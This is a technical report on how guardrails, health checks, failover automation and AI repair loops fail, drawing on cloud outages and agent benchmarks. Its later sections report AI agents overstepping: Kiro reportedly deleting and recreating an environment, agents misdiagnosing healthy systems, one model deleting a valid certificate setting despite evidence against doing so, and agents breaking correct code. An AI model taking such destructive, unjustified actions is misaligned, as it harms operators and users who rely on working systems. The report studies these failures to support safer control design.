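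The two-pass design has a weakness of its own, which is that its load depends on how much it flags. Suppose the second pass takes ten times as long as the first. If the first pass flags 8.5% of calls, the average check takes 1.85 times as long as a first pass alone. If the agents take on unfamiliar work and the flagged share rises to 20%, the average check takes three times as long. A guardrail that had been running at a comfortable utilisation of 0.6 would then be at 0.97, with no increase in traffic. (The timings are invented, but the effect would occur with any slow second pass.)

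A company can also give each team or customer its own share of the guardrail's capacity, so that slow calls delay only whoever sent them. However, a busy team or customer then cannot use capacity that another leaves idle.

### How a bot filter took down part of the web

Cloudflare runs a network that sits between websites and their visitors. About a fifth of the world's websites use it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline* (2025). On 18 November 2025 the network failed for several hours. The outage affected services including ChatGPT, the video generator Sora and, reportedly, Claude.

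*Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) traced the outage to a filter. Cloudflare uses a machine-learning model to give each request a bot score, which estimates whether a person or a program sent it. Website owners can write rules that block likely bots. The model reads a file that lists its features, the traits of a request that it considers. Cloudflare rebuilds this file every five minutes and sends it to its whole network so that the model can adapt to new kinds of bot.

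The model used about 60 features, and the software reserved memory for up to 200, a precaution that kept the filter from using unlimited memory. At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions on the database that produces the file. This was also a precaution, part of an effort to keep one user's bad query from affecting others. But the change caused the database to list many features more than once, and the file grew past 200 entries. The software detected this but had no instructions for handling it, so it crashed.

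The effect on customers depended on their version of Cloudflare's proxy, the program that handles all traffic. On the new version, requests that relied on the bot filter produced error pages. The old version kept running but gave every request a score of zero, which customers' rules treated as a sign of a bot. Websites that used the score to block bots therefore turned away many human visitors. Websites on the old version that did not use the score were unaffected.

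Engineers had trouble finding the cause because the network kept recovering. They were updating the database one part at a time, and every five minutes the query that built the file ran on some part of it. The file was good or bad depending on whether that part had received the update, so the network failed, recovered when a good file arrived, and failed again. Because faults inside a system rarely behave like this, the engineers suspected an attack. Their suspicion grew when Cloudflare's public status page, which ran on another company's equipment, went down at the same time by coincidence.

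An automated test detected the problem at 11:31. Engineers first investigated a storage service that was returning errors, and did not concentrate on restoring an earlier version of the feature file until 13:37. They stopped production of new files at 14:24 and had most traffic flowing by 14:30. The remaining services recovered by 17:06, after a backlog of login attempts and retries briefly overloaded the customer dashboard.

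Cloudflare's error reporting added to the damage because its debugging tools automatically attach extra information to each unexpected error. There were so many errors that this work took enough processor time to slow down the requests that did get through. Spotify's extra logging had the same effect during its second retry storm. Any monitor that does more work for each error uses the most resources when the service has the least to spare. Cloudflare has since promised to keep error reports from overwhelming the system.

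### What it costs to fail open or fail closed

When a check breaks, the system still has to handle the requests it can no longer judge. Cloudflare's new proxy failed closed, returning error pages to visitors because the bot filter could not score their requests. Nobody had decided that a website should go offline whenever its bot filter breaks. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) says that the proxy should have let the traffic through.

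The old proxy had no clear policy on whether to fail open or closed. It recorded a missing score as zero, so it failed closed for websites whose rules blocked low scores and open for those that ignored them. If the proxy had marked the score as missing, customers could at least have written a rule for that case.

Google Cloud had a similar failure on 12 June 2025, according to Google's incident report, reproduced in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025). A program called Service Control checks whether each request is authorised and within the customer's quota. At about 10:45 am Pacific time, someone added a policy with blank fields, and it spread to every region within seconds. The blank fields made Service Control crash repeatedly around the world, and customers of many Google products received errors. Google promised to divide the program into separate parts that fail open,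 so that requests can still go through when a check breaks.

Whether failing open is wise depends on the check. If a quota check fails open, some customers use more than their allowance for an hour or two, but if an authorisation check does, strangers can read private data. Dividing the program makes it possible to treat the two checks differently.

A rough calculation can help decide between failing open and failing closed. Let h be the share of requests that are harmful, D the damage from letting a harmful request through, and B the damage from blocking a legitimate one. While an otherwise perfect filter is broken, failing open does hD damage per request on average, and failing closed does (1 − h)B. Failing open does less damage when D/B is less than (1 − h)/h. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, failing open is better only if letting a harmful request through does less than about 10,000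 times as much damage as blocking a legitimate one.

A bot filter easily meets that condition, because one more automated visit usually does a website very little harm, but an agent's guardrail may not. If the agent tries to delete a database, a wrong approval could destroy a company's records, while a wrongful block may delay the work by ten minutes.

The calculation leaves out that both the harmful share and B can rise during an outage. Attackers may notice that a filter is down, or cause the failure themselves. If the harmful share then rises from one in 10,000 to one in 100, the threshold falls from about 10,000 to 99, and failing open may no longer be the less harmful choice. B also tends to rise as an outage continues, which favors failing open. Most people can wait ten minutes for an agent to finish a task, but a hospital or a payment service may not be able to wait three hours.

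Claude Code fails closed, meaning that it blocks an action when the model behind its classifier is unavailable or cannot evaluate the action. Anthropic's documentation lists error messages for these cases, which may be temporary. It also lists an error for a session whose record has become too long for the classifier to read, which waiting won't fix.

A time limit on each check protects the queue but leaves some calls without a verdict. In the earlier example, cutting off the slow checks after 30 milliseconds would reduce utilisation from 0.992 to 0.83. The slow checks make up 2% of the total, or about 5,800 an hour at 80 calls a second, and the guardrail would still have to allow or block each of those calls. Zhou and colleagues draw the same conclusion about limits on how much text a guardrail may produce.

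If a check's time limit includes time spent in the queue, an overload will cause even simple checks to time out. A guardrail that fails open would then let requests through unchecked when traffic is heaviest, and one that fails closed would block every agent that shares it. Starting the timer when the check begins avoids this, but then nothing limits the time spent in the queue.

### Designs between the two

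By May 2026, Cloudflare had changed its software to reject a feature file it cannot read and keep using the last one that worked, an approach it calls "fail stale". The bot filter fails open only if no old file is available. For other products, the company reviewed each kind of failure and decided whether reduced protection would be better than no service.

Using the last good file would have done little harm in the November outage. The file was recent, and engineers eventually fixed the problem by restoring an earlier version. At worst, the model would have been slower to recognise new bots. Old data is riskier for a permissions check, which may still admit an employee dismissed that morning. Such a check needs an age limit on its data and should fail closed once the data passes that limit.

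Restoring an old configuration also helps only if the new one is at fault and the check still works. In Google's February 2026 outage, engineers restored the previous configuration but still had to add capacity to stabilise the filter. To avoid this, an automatic rollback would have had to happen before the filter lost its servers.

Another option is to let an agent continue with work that cannot do lasting damage. Claude Code's list of harmless tools allows this, though it was presumably meant to save time. Reading and searching don't involve the classifier, so an agent should be able to keep studying a program while the classifier is down and make its changes later. This helps an agent that spends an hour reading before it edits anything, but does little for one whose whole task is to send messages or process refunds.

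A simpler check can also take over from the one that failed. Fixed rules are fast and predictable, though they cannot take an action's context into account. During an outage, a company might use them to block deletions and payments but allow routine edits. This loses some protection and usefulness, but less protection than failing fully open and less usefulness than failing fully closed.

Prince writes that Cloudflare's email filter lost access to one source of data on senders' reputations during the November outage. The filter kept working with other evidence, but it was less accurate and caught less spam. Email continued to arrive, and Cloudflare found no critical effect on customers.

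A backup works best if it does not depend on whatever broke the main check. At 13:05, engineers switched two of Cloudflare's internal services to an older version of the proxy. This reduced the errors, but the older version read the same oversized file, so it had a milder form of the same fault. An AI company with a smaller model as its backup guardrail could have a similar problem if both models run on the same overloaded servers or read the same faulty policy.

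### Kill switches and emergency access

If no automatic fallback works, people need a kill switch to turn the filter off. Using it has the same effect as the filter failing open, except that a person decides when.

Google had built a kill switch for the part of Service Control that crashed in June 2025. Engineers found the cause within ten minutes, had the switch ready after about 25 minutes and finished applying it after 40. Many regions then recovered, but the largest took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes because so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded the database they depended on.

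A kill switch is also software and can have faults. Cloudflare promised to build more of them after its November outage, but an existing one caused the company's next outage on 5 December 2025. Engineers were updating a filter to protect customers from a newly discovered weakness in React, a popular tool for building websites (Cloudflare, 2025). An internal testing tool could not handle the update. The tool did not affect customers' traffic and nobody needed it at the time, so the engineers used the kill switch to disable it.

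The switch had worked in several earlier incidents, but nobody had used it on a rule that runs another set of rules. The proxy correctly skipped the rule, but then looked for the results the rule would have produced. There were none, so the proxy returned errors instead of web pages. The outage lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic. Customers on the new proxy were not affected, because it is written in a programming language that prevents this kind of mistake.

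Cloudflare was introducing the filter update gradually, but the kill switch took effect across the network within seconds because it had to be fast enough for emergencies. Engineers therefore can't catch a mistake on a few servers first, and have to test the switch in advance on every kind of rule it may need to disable. They could also use a slower method when nothing is urgent, as on this occasion.

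An off switch doesn't help if an outage keeps people from reaching it. OpenAI's engineers knew within minutes which program to delete, but they could not delete it. Cloudflare says its own security systems kept staff from the tools they needed in both of its outages. In November, customers also could not log in to change their settings, because the login page used Turnstile, Cloudflare's test for telling people from bots, and Turnstile was down. Only customers who were already logged in, or whose programs had their own access keys, still had access.

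Engineers call the solution "break-glass" access, a separate way into a system for emergencies. Cloudflare had such access before the outages, but only for a handful of people and with few tools. By May 2026, it had set up backup routes to 18 important services, and more than 200 employees had practised using them on 7 April.

Every emergency route also bypasses normal security, so an attacker who finds one may need no other way in. Cloudflare does not say how it protects the new routes. A company can limit the danger by recording each use, alerting other staff and making the access expire soon, as long as these precautions do not depend on the systems that may be down.

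The tools that tell people about an outage can also fail because of it. Google's public status page relied on the infrastructure that failed in June 2025, so its first notice appeared about an hour after the crashes began. Some customers ran their own monitoring on Google Cloud and lost that too.

For AI agents, the dependency can be less obvious. Suppose a company's engineers use an agent to change their servers, and a faulty update causes the agent's guardrail to block everything. If they ask the agent to reverse the update, the guardrail will block that as well. The engineers need a way to restore the old version themselves, and need to have practised it recently enough to remember how.

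## Failover and cleanup automation that removes healthy capacity

Most cloud services use automation to replace broken servers. This automation can take machines out of service, so its mistakes can remove healthy ones.

### How failover works

A load balancer is a program that spreads incoming requests over a group of servers. Every few seconds, a health checker sends each server a small test request. If a server fails the test, the load balancer sends that server's share of requests to the others, which is called failover. Other automation may then shut the server down and start a new one.

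AWS's *Choosing the right health check with Elastic Load Balancing* distinguishes three kinds of health check. A liveness check tests only whether the server responds, a local check tests whether the server's own software and disks work, and a dependency check tests whether the server can reach the other systems it needs.

These systems all assume that a failed check means a failed server. But a fault in the checker or the network, or a late response, looks the same as a broken server. When servers share a dependency, a problem with it can also make every server's dependency check fail at once.

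The consultancy Cloudsoft describes an application whose health check needed a response from its database. Under very heavy load the database slowed down and the checks timed out, so the load balancer removed the application servers and other automation replaced them. New servers couldn't help, because the database was the bottleneck. The application went offline for a few minutes, the load on the database fell to zero, the checks passed, and the cycle began again. The alerting system never paged engineers, because it waited for 15 minutes of downtime and each cycle was shorter than that. Without the check, the application would have been slow but still available.

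### An old address plan and the cleanup that deleted it

The best-documented case is the AWS outage of 19 and 20 October 2025, which began at 11:48 pm Pacific time in Northern Virginia and lasted about 14 and a half hours. Users lost access to services including ChatGPT and the AI search service Perplexity, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hours-long AWS outage takes numerous services offline* (2025). AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes three pieces of automation that failed in different ways, where each failure created the conditions for the next.

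It started with DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services depend. Programs find DynamoDB through DNS. One program, the DNS Planner, monitors the health and capacity of DynamoDB's load balancers and regularly produces a plan for which of them should receive traffic. Three copies of another program, the DNS Enactor, apply the plans. They run independently in separate groups of data centres, so the others can carry on if one fails.

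Before applying a plan, an Enactor checked once that the plan was newer than the one in force. The Enactor then worked through DynamoDB's addresses, retrying any that another Enactor was updating. That night one Enactor was unusually slow. While it worked, the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them to every address. The slow Enactor then reached the main regional address and replaced the new plan with its old one, because it was relying on its original check, which was now out of date.

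At the same time, the second Enactor started a cleanup that deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied. The cleanup deleted the slow Enactor's plan because of its age, even though that plan was now in force. This left the main address with an empty record, so all new connections to DynamoDB in the region failed.

The deletion also left every Enactor unable to apply another plan, so the record stayed empty until people repaired it. A chance overlap in timing had triggered the failure, which then persisted without a feedback loop. Engineers had traced the problem to DNS by 12:38 am and restored the records by 2:25 am. Clients reconnected over the next 15 minutes, as their stored copies of the old answer expired.

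### Leases that expired before the system could renew them

AWS's EC2 service rents out virtual machines that run on physical servers. A management program holds a lease on each server and renews it by checking the server every few minutes. EC2 places new virtual machines only on servers with a current lease.

The lease check depends on DynamoDB, so leases began to run out after 11:48 pm. Virtual machines that were already running stayed healthy. But once a lease expired, EC2 no longer counted the server as available, even though the hardware still worked. Customers who asked for new machines received errors about insufficient capacity.

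When DynamoDB came back at 2:25 am, the management program tried to renew leases across the region. It had so many to renew that attempts timed out before they finished, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue. The queue kept the failure going after the trigger had passed, which makes this a metastable failure.

Engineers had no established procedure for this and tried several measures. At 4:14 am they limited incoming work and began restarting selected machines that ran the management program, to empty their queues. Every server had a lease again by 5:28 am. Restoring the leases took another three hours after the DynamoDB fault, which had lasted a little over two and a half hours.

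### Health checks that withdrew working machines

A new virtual machine can't communicate until another program sends out its network settings. That program now had a large backlog, and by 6:21 am its delays were growing. New machines started but had to wait for a working connection.

AWS's Network Load Balancer service brought some of these machines into use before their networks were ready. Some health checks then failed even though the load balancer and the servers behind it were healthy. A check could alternate rapidly between failing and passing, which is called flapping. The automation removed a component from DNS each time its check failed and put it back when the check passed.

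These changes added work for the health-checking system, which slowed down. The delayed checks triggered a larger failover that withdrew capacity from whole availability zones (AWS's separate groups of data centres). Applications had connection errors when the remaining capacity could not carry their load.

AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 am, and engineers turned off automatic failover at 9:36 am. All the healthy load balancer components then came back into service and the connection errors ended. The network delays that had triggered the flapping continued until 10:36 am, so the errors stopped while the original fault was still present. This is unusually direct evidence that the failover system itself was causing the harm. Engineers turned it back on at 2:09 pm.

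From 7:04 am, the false health check failures also caused automation to terminate machines inside Lambda, a service that runs short programs on demand. Because EC2 still had trouble starting new machines, Lambda remained short of capacity until 11:27 am. When credentials expired on machines in Redshift, a data analysis service, automation began to replace them, but no replacements were available, and the affected databases could not answer queries in the meantime. AWS finished restoring those databases at 4:05 am on 21 October, almost 14 hours after the main outage had ended. Automation that starts the replacement before it retires the old machine would avoid this loss of capacity, but it would mean briefly paying for both.

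### Why removing two servers can overload the other eight

Suppose ten servers each run at 85% of capacity, and faulty checks remove two healthy ones. The remaining eight would have to carry the same load, which is 8.5 / 8 = 106% of their capacity.

The eight servers now fall behind by half a server-second of work every second. After 80 seconds the backlog is 40 server-seconds, and a new request waits 40 / 8 = 5 seconds. If the health check waits in the same queue and times out after five seconds, the eight servers begin to fail their checks too. Removing one of them raises the load on the rest to 121%, and removing another raises it to 142%. The first two removals were errors. The later checks correctly detect slow servers, but those servers are slow only because of the earlier removals.

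In general, a group of N servers at utilisation u stays below full load only if it loses fewer than N(1 − u) of them:

| Healthy servers removed from ten | Load on the rest, starting at 50% | Starting at 70% | Starting at 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 78% | 94% |
| 2 | 63% | 88% | 106% |
| 3 | 71% | 100% | 121% |
| 5 | 100% | 140% | 170% |

The same arithmetic applies to servers that run AI models. Their processors are expensive, so operators have a reason to keep them busy, and a replacement server may need minutes to load a large model before it can take work.

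### Limits on automatic removal

After the outage, AWS said it would limit how much capacity a single load balancer can remove when failed health checks cause a failover. In the example, a safe limit would be one server when utilisation is 85% and two when it is 70%, so the limit should change with the load through the day.

A limit sometimes keeps broken servers in use. If the two servers in the example really are broken and the load balancer keeps sending them traffic, a fifth of requests fail, but the other eight servers stay at 85% of capacity. Removing the two without also reducing traffic overloads the eight and can bring down the whole group. The best response is to remove the two and reject about 6% of requests, which brings the eight down to full capacity. Rejecting slightly more leaves some room.

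A load balancer can also ignore its health checks when too many fail at once. If each of ten servers is independently broken 1% of the time, five or more will be broken at once about one time in 40 million, so a fault in the checker, its network or a shared dependency is a far more likely explanation. Envoy, a widely used program for routing traffic, has such a safeguard. According to its *Panic threshold*, Envoy ignores health status by default when fewer than half of the servers appear available, and operators can choose whether it then sends traffic to all of them or to none. For the ten servers at 85%, the default would act too late, because the overload begins with eight servers left and the threshold applies only below five.

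The opposite error is to trust a check just because it returns a response. AWS had designed its customer support site to bypass an account system if that system failed to respond. During the October outage, the account system instead returned invalid data, and the site locked out legitimate users for almost three hours.

### Slower decisions and fresher information

Flapping is easier to prevent than to stop. AWS's *REL11-BP02 Fail over to healthy resources* lists overly sensitive detection and the lack of a waiting period before a component returns to service as common mistakes that contribute to flapping.

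Separate thresholds for removal and return reduce both repeated status changes and the removal of healthy servers. For example, a load balancer might remove a server after three failed checks in a row and return it after five passes in a row. If results strictly alternate between pass and fail, this rule never removes the server, while a rule that acts on every result changes the server's status each time. If a healthy server fails 10% of its checks at random, the chance that three given checks in a row all fail is one in a thousand.

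The drawback is that removal and return both take longer. With a check every ten seconds, a broken server may receive traffic for up to 30 seconds instead of ten, and a wrongly removed server stays out for most of a minute. Slow return can therefore prolong a capacity shortage, so it works best with a limit on removals.

Thresholds do not help a checker that slows down when many results change. All Things Distributed's *Standing on the shoulders of giants* (2023) points out that periods of stress and rapid change are the worst times for a system to slow down. It discusses a design called constant work. A health checker built this way might send the complete list of results every round, whether or not anything has changed, so that flapping adds nothing to its load. The drawback is that it does some unnecessary work when results are stable.

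The DynamoDB failure calls for a different remedy, which is to check that a plan is newer than the current one at the moment of writing it. Suppose the slow Enactor holds plan 100 and starts when plan 99 is in force. By the time it reaches the main address, plan 130 is in force. If the Enactor can replace the current plan only when that plan is older than 100, and the comparison and the write happen as one step, plan 100 can't overwrite plan 130. A cleanup process that never deletes the plan in force would also have prevented the empty record. AWS disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide and promised to fix the timing fault and add protections against incorrect plans before turning them back on.

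### When a language model chooses the repair

Conventional failover has a short list of actions, each triggered by a specific condition. An operations agent built on a language model can take any action its access allows, and it can respond to a written complaint as well as a failed check. It may therefore find repairs that no fixed rule covers, but it may also try to repair a healthy system.

There is little public evidence from live systems. The closest case is an interruption at AWS in mid-December 2025. The Standard summarises a Financial Times report that engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, to make changes to a system used by customers. Kiro reportedly decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. Amazon disputes this account and attributes the event to a misconfigured access role, which it says could have caused the same problem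 with any tool. It also says that only a cost-tracking service in one region was affected. According to The Decoder, employees told the Financial Times about a second incident with another AI tool, but Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false".

The two explanations of the December event are compatible, since an agent can delete only what its role permits. However, neither account says that a false alarm started the incident or that the environment was healthy beforehand. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue from an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that public material about an incident often contains very little information.

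Controlled trials provide better evidence. *FaulT-Bench* (Tseng, Bogahawatta et al., 2026) tested three agents by giving them false fault reports in 72 scenarios where the computer network was healthy. The agents wrongly diagnosed a fault in 11% to 24% of the runs they completed. In those runs, they usually disproved the reported symptom but kept searching until they found a harmless condition to blame. The agents with the highest and lowest rates used the same model, but the one with the highest rate also had troubleshooting playbooks, which apparently gave it more faults to look for.

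Across the three agents, the share of false diagnoses rose from 17% with standard technical reports to 47% with vague reports that named no device or address the agent could check. The agents only diagnosed problems, but if an agent had acted on every diagnosis, a hundred false reports would have led to between 11 and 24 needless repairs at the rates for standard reports.

Even when a system has a real fault, an agent can misdiagnose it, because live systems also produce harmless disturbances. In *SREGym*, Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) added disturbances that cleared up by themselves, such as a program that crashed and restarted. Every agent they tested then diagnosed the real fault less often, with Claude Code falling from 73% to 63%. The agents treated the first plausible anomaly as the cause, and in several cases they found evidence of the real fault and disregarded it. Clark and colleagues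 also note that in 8 of 18 problems in an earlier benchmark, repeatedly restarting programs could clear the alert without fixing the defect. An agent that takes a cleared alert as proof of repair assumes, as a health checker does, that the signal it monitors reflects the system's actual condition.

Agents also damage healthy systems when someone blames the wrong component. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on work that was already correct. The agents then received a message or file with a false claim that this work had caused a later problem. They could see evidence supporting the work but could not access the facts needed to settle the question, so the right response was to leave it alone and ask for more information. Instead, they damaged it in 12.5% of runs with the most careful model and 60% with the least careful.

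In one task, an infrastructure manager blamed a valid certificate setting for a connection error. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged that the website needed the setting for secure connections and that no replacement certificate existed, then deleted the setting. The stronger models often made harmful changes after finding evidence against them, so giving an agent better diagnostic information may not be enough to prevent this.

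None of these trials shows whether an agent does more good than harm over a whole shift. Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SRE-Marathon* by putting agents in charge of live test services for a nominal 90 minutes. The researchers injected about sixty faults in the first hour and removed each one after 4 to 12 minutes. Every two minutes the agent saw the alerts and could restart, roll back or reconfigure services. The researchers then compared the number of failed and slow requests with the number in a run where nobody intervened.

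Six of the 18 combinations of agent and model left users worse off than doing nothing, by 50% in the worst case. The other twelve reduced the harm, by up to 23%. Five of the six harmful combinations used Kimi K2.5, and the same five agents did better than doing nothing when they ran on GPT-5.6 Luna. A fixed script with no language model made things 11% worse, so the risk is not unique to AI.

The agent with the worst result took only 1.5% of its actions outside the services affected by the incident, so confining it to those services would not have prevented that result. Another agent took 35% of its actions outside them and left users about as well off as if it had done nothing. These figures average runs on only three applications, so chance may explain part of the difference. The fault schedule was also deliberately harsh, with about six faults active at a time, and neither model was among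 the strongest available.

### Checks that do not depend on the agent's diagnosis

*AI in SRE* (Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues) describes how Google limits its operations agents. To take a group of servers out of service, an agent must send a request to a separate control program, which checks that enough capacity will remain and enforces a global rate limit on such actions. The control program applies the same rules to people. The risk assessment takes current conditions into account, because a withdrawal that may be safe on a normal day may be dangerous during a regional peak.

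Google also requires tools to support a dry run, which predicts the effect of an action without carrying it out. In the ten-server example, a dry run would show that removing two servers puts the rest at 106%, and the control program could block the removal even if the agent was certain that both were broken. The program should repeat the check just before acting, because a fault can clear or the load can rise during an agent's turn, which could last up to 110 seconds in Tian and colleagues' trial.

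A capacity check can't protect something that exists only once, such as the certificate setting. For these cases, Mao and colleagues tested a gate that blocked irreversible actions until the agent cited new, checkable evidence or a user confirmed the action a second time. Across two models and four agent programs, the share of runs with damage fell from 42% to 12%. A written instruction to require such evidence, without the gate, lowered it to 13%. Every accusation in the experiment was false, so blocking an action could only help. When a fault is real, the gate might delay an urgent repair, and the experiment did not measure how often.

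## Checks that trigger themselves and repair loops that do not end

A check triggers itself when its verdict causes an event that the check then inspects. For example, when a gate sends an agent back to work, the same gate checks the agent's next attempt. If the agent cannot meet the gate's condition, this loop can run forever even if every verdict is correct.

### How a Stop hook can keep an agent from stopping

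The clearest documented case comes from Claude Code, which lets users attach their own scripts, called hooks, to fixed points in the agent's work. According to Anthropic, a Stop hook runs whenever the agent finishes responding and can block it from ending its turn. A team might use one to make sure all tests pass before the agent stops.

Suppose one test needs a database that is offline. The agent finishes its work and tries to stop. The script runs the tests, finds the failure and blocks the stop. Claude Code then passes the script's reason to the agent as its next instruction. The agent replies that it cannot start the database and tries to stop again, but the script finds the same failure and blocks it again. Each block leads to exactly one more, so r equals 1 and the chain never ends on its own.

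Claude Code therefore gives each Stop hook a field called stop_hook_active, which is true when the agent is continuing because of an earlier block. The field is a re-entry guard, a marker showing that a check is running because of its own earlier verdict. It has no effect unless the hook's script reads it. In its 2025 documentation, Anthropic told hook authors to check the field to keep Claude Code "from running indefinitely". In its current guide, it advises them to make the script exit early if the field is true.

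Claude Code leaves this decision to the script's author because only the author knows what the script is testing. Blocking the agent again is useless if the database is offline, but it may help if the agent has one more bug to fix.

The simple version of the guard rules out that second kind of block. Suppose three tests fail, and after the first block the agent repairs two of them. When it tries to stop again, the field is true, so the script lets it stop without checking the third. The hook guarantees only one reminder, though the user may think it guarantees passing tests. A more thorough script could count the failing tests each time, keep blocking while the number falls, and once it stops falling, let the agent stop with a warning that lists the tests still failing.

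Claude Code now also has a built-in limit: after eight blocks in a row, it overrides the next one and ends the turn with a warning. Users can raise this cap if a hook needs more rounds. The count returns to zero every time the agent calls a tool, so the cap stops an agent that only explains why it can't start the database. It never stops one that edits a file or reruns the tests after each block, even though that loop costs more to run.

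That loop can use a lot of compute, because a hook may start a second agent to inspect the code, with up to 50 rounds of tool use each time. Users can also create a loop without writing a script. The /goal command is a built-in Stop hook that keeps the agent working towards a condition, and a model checks whether the agent has met it.

A check can also trigger itself by changing what it watches. Claude Code can run a script after the agent edits a file, or after any change to the file on disk. A script that reformats the file won't trigger itself under the first setting, because that setting ignores changes made outside the agent's editing tools. Under the second, the script's own edit could start it again. A single script would probably stop, because it would find nothing to reformat on the next run, but two scripts that enforce different styles could undo each other's changes indefinitely.

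### The arithmetic of repair

In a repair loop, an agent writes code, a program tests it, the agent receives the errors and repairs the code, and the program tests it again. Unlike the agent with the offline database, this agent changes its work each round, so it can get closer to finishing or further away.

If each repair removes one defect and introduces b new ones on average, the formula for chains of corrections applies with b in place of r. A program with D defects then needs D / (1 − b) repairs on average. With three defects, that is 6 repairs at b = 0.5 and 15 at b = 0.8. At b = 1 or more, the average number of defects never falls, though a run may still finish by chance.

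Each repair attempt also uses more tokens than the one before, because the agent usually rereads the whole history of its attempts. If the first attempt starts with a context of c tokens and each attempt adds t more, the agent reads c tokens on the first attempt, c + t on the second, and kc + tk(k − 1)/2 in total over k attempts. With c = 20,000 and t = 5,000, ten attempts require 425,000 tokens and fifty require 7.1 million, almost 17 times as many.

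Together, the two formulas show how quickly a slightly careless repairer becomes expensive. For a program that starts with three defects:

| New defects per repair (b) | Repairs needed on average | Tokens read over that many repairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 75,000 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 195,000 |
| 0.8 | 15 | 825,000 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 2.8 million |
| 0.95 | 60 | 10 million |

The bill may be lower than these figures, since providers often charge less for text the server has already processed. Agent software can also shorten the context by summarising old attempts, but the agent may then lose its record of what it has tried and repeat it.

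### Whether repeated correction helps

Two results from 2023 framed the early debate. *Does Fixing Break Security?* (Agyekum and Santos, 2026) reports gains of about 20% from *Self-Refine*, a method in which a model criticises and revises its own output. Jie Huang and colleagues found that a model's reasoning did not reliably improve without an outside signal of an error, according to *Looping Is Not Reliability* (Gao, Yang and Yang, 2026).

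Later studies of models correcting themselves without an outside test have mostly supported the sceptics. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025) found that repeated rounds did not consistently raise accuracy for models of any size, and that any gains levelled off early. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) offers a possible reason why stronger models also struggle. GPT-3.5 reached a correction rate of 68% after three rounds, while a stronger DeepSeek model stopped at 20% after one. Calculation slips made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but only 22% of DeepSeek's. A model can find a slip by checking its sums, but if it has misunderstood the problem, it will probably misunderstand it again. The comparison covers only three models, all now old.

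Outside tests help a great deal. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026), all seven models tested produced better code when they could repair it, and most of the gain came in the first two rounds. They usually fixed undefined names, but had more trouble with code that ran but gave the wrong answer.

Gao and colleagues measured how much tests add to a model's own judgment of whether its code is finished. They recorded 900 runs in which a small model repaired short Python functions, then compared rules for when to stop. When the loop stopped as soon as the model declared the function finished, 29.5% of the accepted functions were wrong. Requiring the function to also pass the tests that the model could see cut that to 2.4% and raised the share of runs that ended with a correct, accepted function from 70.3% to 77.8%.

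Even with a test, further rounds of revision can make code worse. In the same 900 runs, the model had to revise its code three times whether or not the code was already right. When it received a detailed, up-to-date test report, 82.0% of its functions were correct after one revision but only 67.3% after two. In 16% of these runs, the model wrote a correct function and later broke it. When it received only a pass or fail result, the share of correct functions stayed at about 70% throughout, so extra rounds are not harmful in themselves.

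Gao and colleagues give the condition under which another round of revision lowers the share of correct programs. Let q be the share of programs that are already correct, α the chance that a revision fixes a wrong program, and β the chance that it breaks a correct one. The round changes the share of correct programs by (1 − q)α − qβ, which is negative when q exceeds α / (α + β).

Suppose a revision fixes half of the wrong programs and breaks a tenth of the correct ones. The threshold is 0.5 / 0.6, or 83%. If half of the programs are correct, another round raises that share to 70%, but if 90% are correct, it lowers the share to 86%. A loop can thus help at first and do damage later, even if the agent gets no worse at repairing code.

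### Why correct code gets worse

Some of the damage comes from the code that runs the loop. In a separate trial, Gao and colleagues gave models functions that were already correct. In five runs on one task, the smaller model replied only that it was done. The loop was built to receive code, so it treated the reply as a broken program and counted a correct function as lost.

Old test reports also caused harm. A larger model broke 34 of 135 correct functions when it received a report of failures from an earlier, faulty version of the code, compared with 4 when the report was current. In one task, the program had to shift letters by four places. An old report described a version that shifted them by twelve, and a smaller model restored that bug in all five runs. The age of the reports may not explain all of the harm, because the larger model also broke 17 functions when the report was meaningless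 filler of the same length.

The tests can also be wrong, especially when a model writes them. A faulty test rejects correct code and starts a needless repair. *ExeCRE* (2026) reduces this problem by estimating how reliable each reference program is and dropping tests that come from doubtful ones. With this filter, accuracy did not fall in the early rounds of correction.

More often, a repair breaks something else. Agyekum and Santos studied this in code that sets up cloud services, where a mistake can expose data. Two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Large, had up to five rounds to fix problems reported by an automatic security checker. In 24.8% of the repair steps, at least part of the code failed a check that had passed before.

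Most of these cases are ambiguous. Suppose the code creates two storage areas, both encrypted, and the repaired version encrypts only one, so the encryption check now passes for one and fails for the other. If we count only checks that go from passing everywhere to failing everywhere, the share of steps with a regression drops to 5.2%. This stricter count leaves out some real damage, such as the lost encryption above, so the true figure probably lies between the two counts.

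The choice of count matters for b. Across all steps, the broad count gives about 0.6 new failures per step and the strict count about 0.06. Neither figure estimates b directly, since one step can fix several defects or none. But fixing three defects would take 7 or 8 repairs if b were 0.6, and just over 3 if b were 0.06.

Steps with a regression changed 140 lines on average, compared with 54 for the others. In most regressions, the model had added, removed or renamed whole configuration blocks and lost security settings in the process. This suggests that b depends partly on how much the agent rewrites, and that asking for small repairs could lower it, although Agyekum and Santos did not test that.

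The average share of checks passed rose from 73.2% before any repair to 83.1% after three rounds and 83.4% after four, then fell to 82.6% after five. Agyekum and Santos recommend stopping after three rounds, and the small later gains support this. The drop after five does not show that the fifth round did harm, because code that passed every check left the loop early and the fifth round contained mostly hard cases.

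These experiments used small or older models and mostly short pieces of code, so stronger agents may have much lower error rates. Longer work may also cause problems of its own. In *SlopCodeBench* (2026), agents repeatedly extended their own programs, and the code became more verbose and less well structured. Better instructions made the initial code cleaner but did not stop the decline. These agents were adding features rather than fixing bugs, so the result applies only partly to repair loops.

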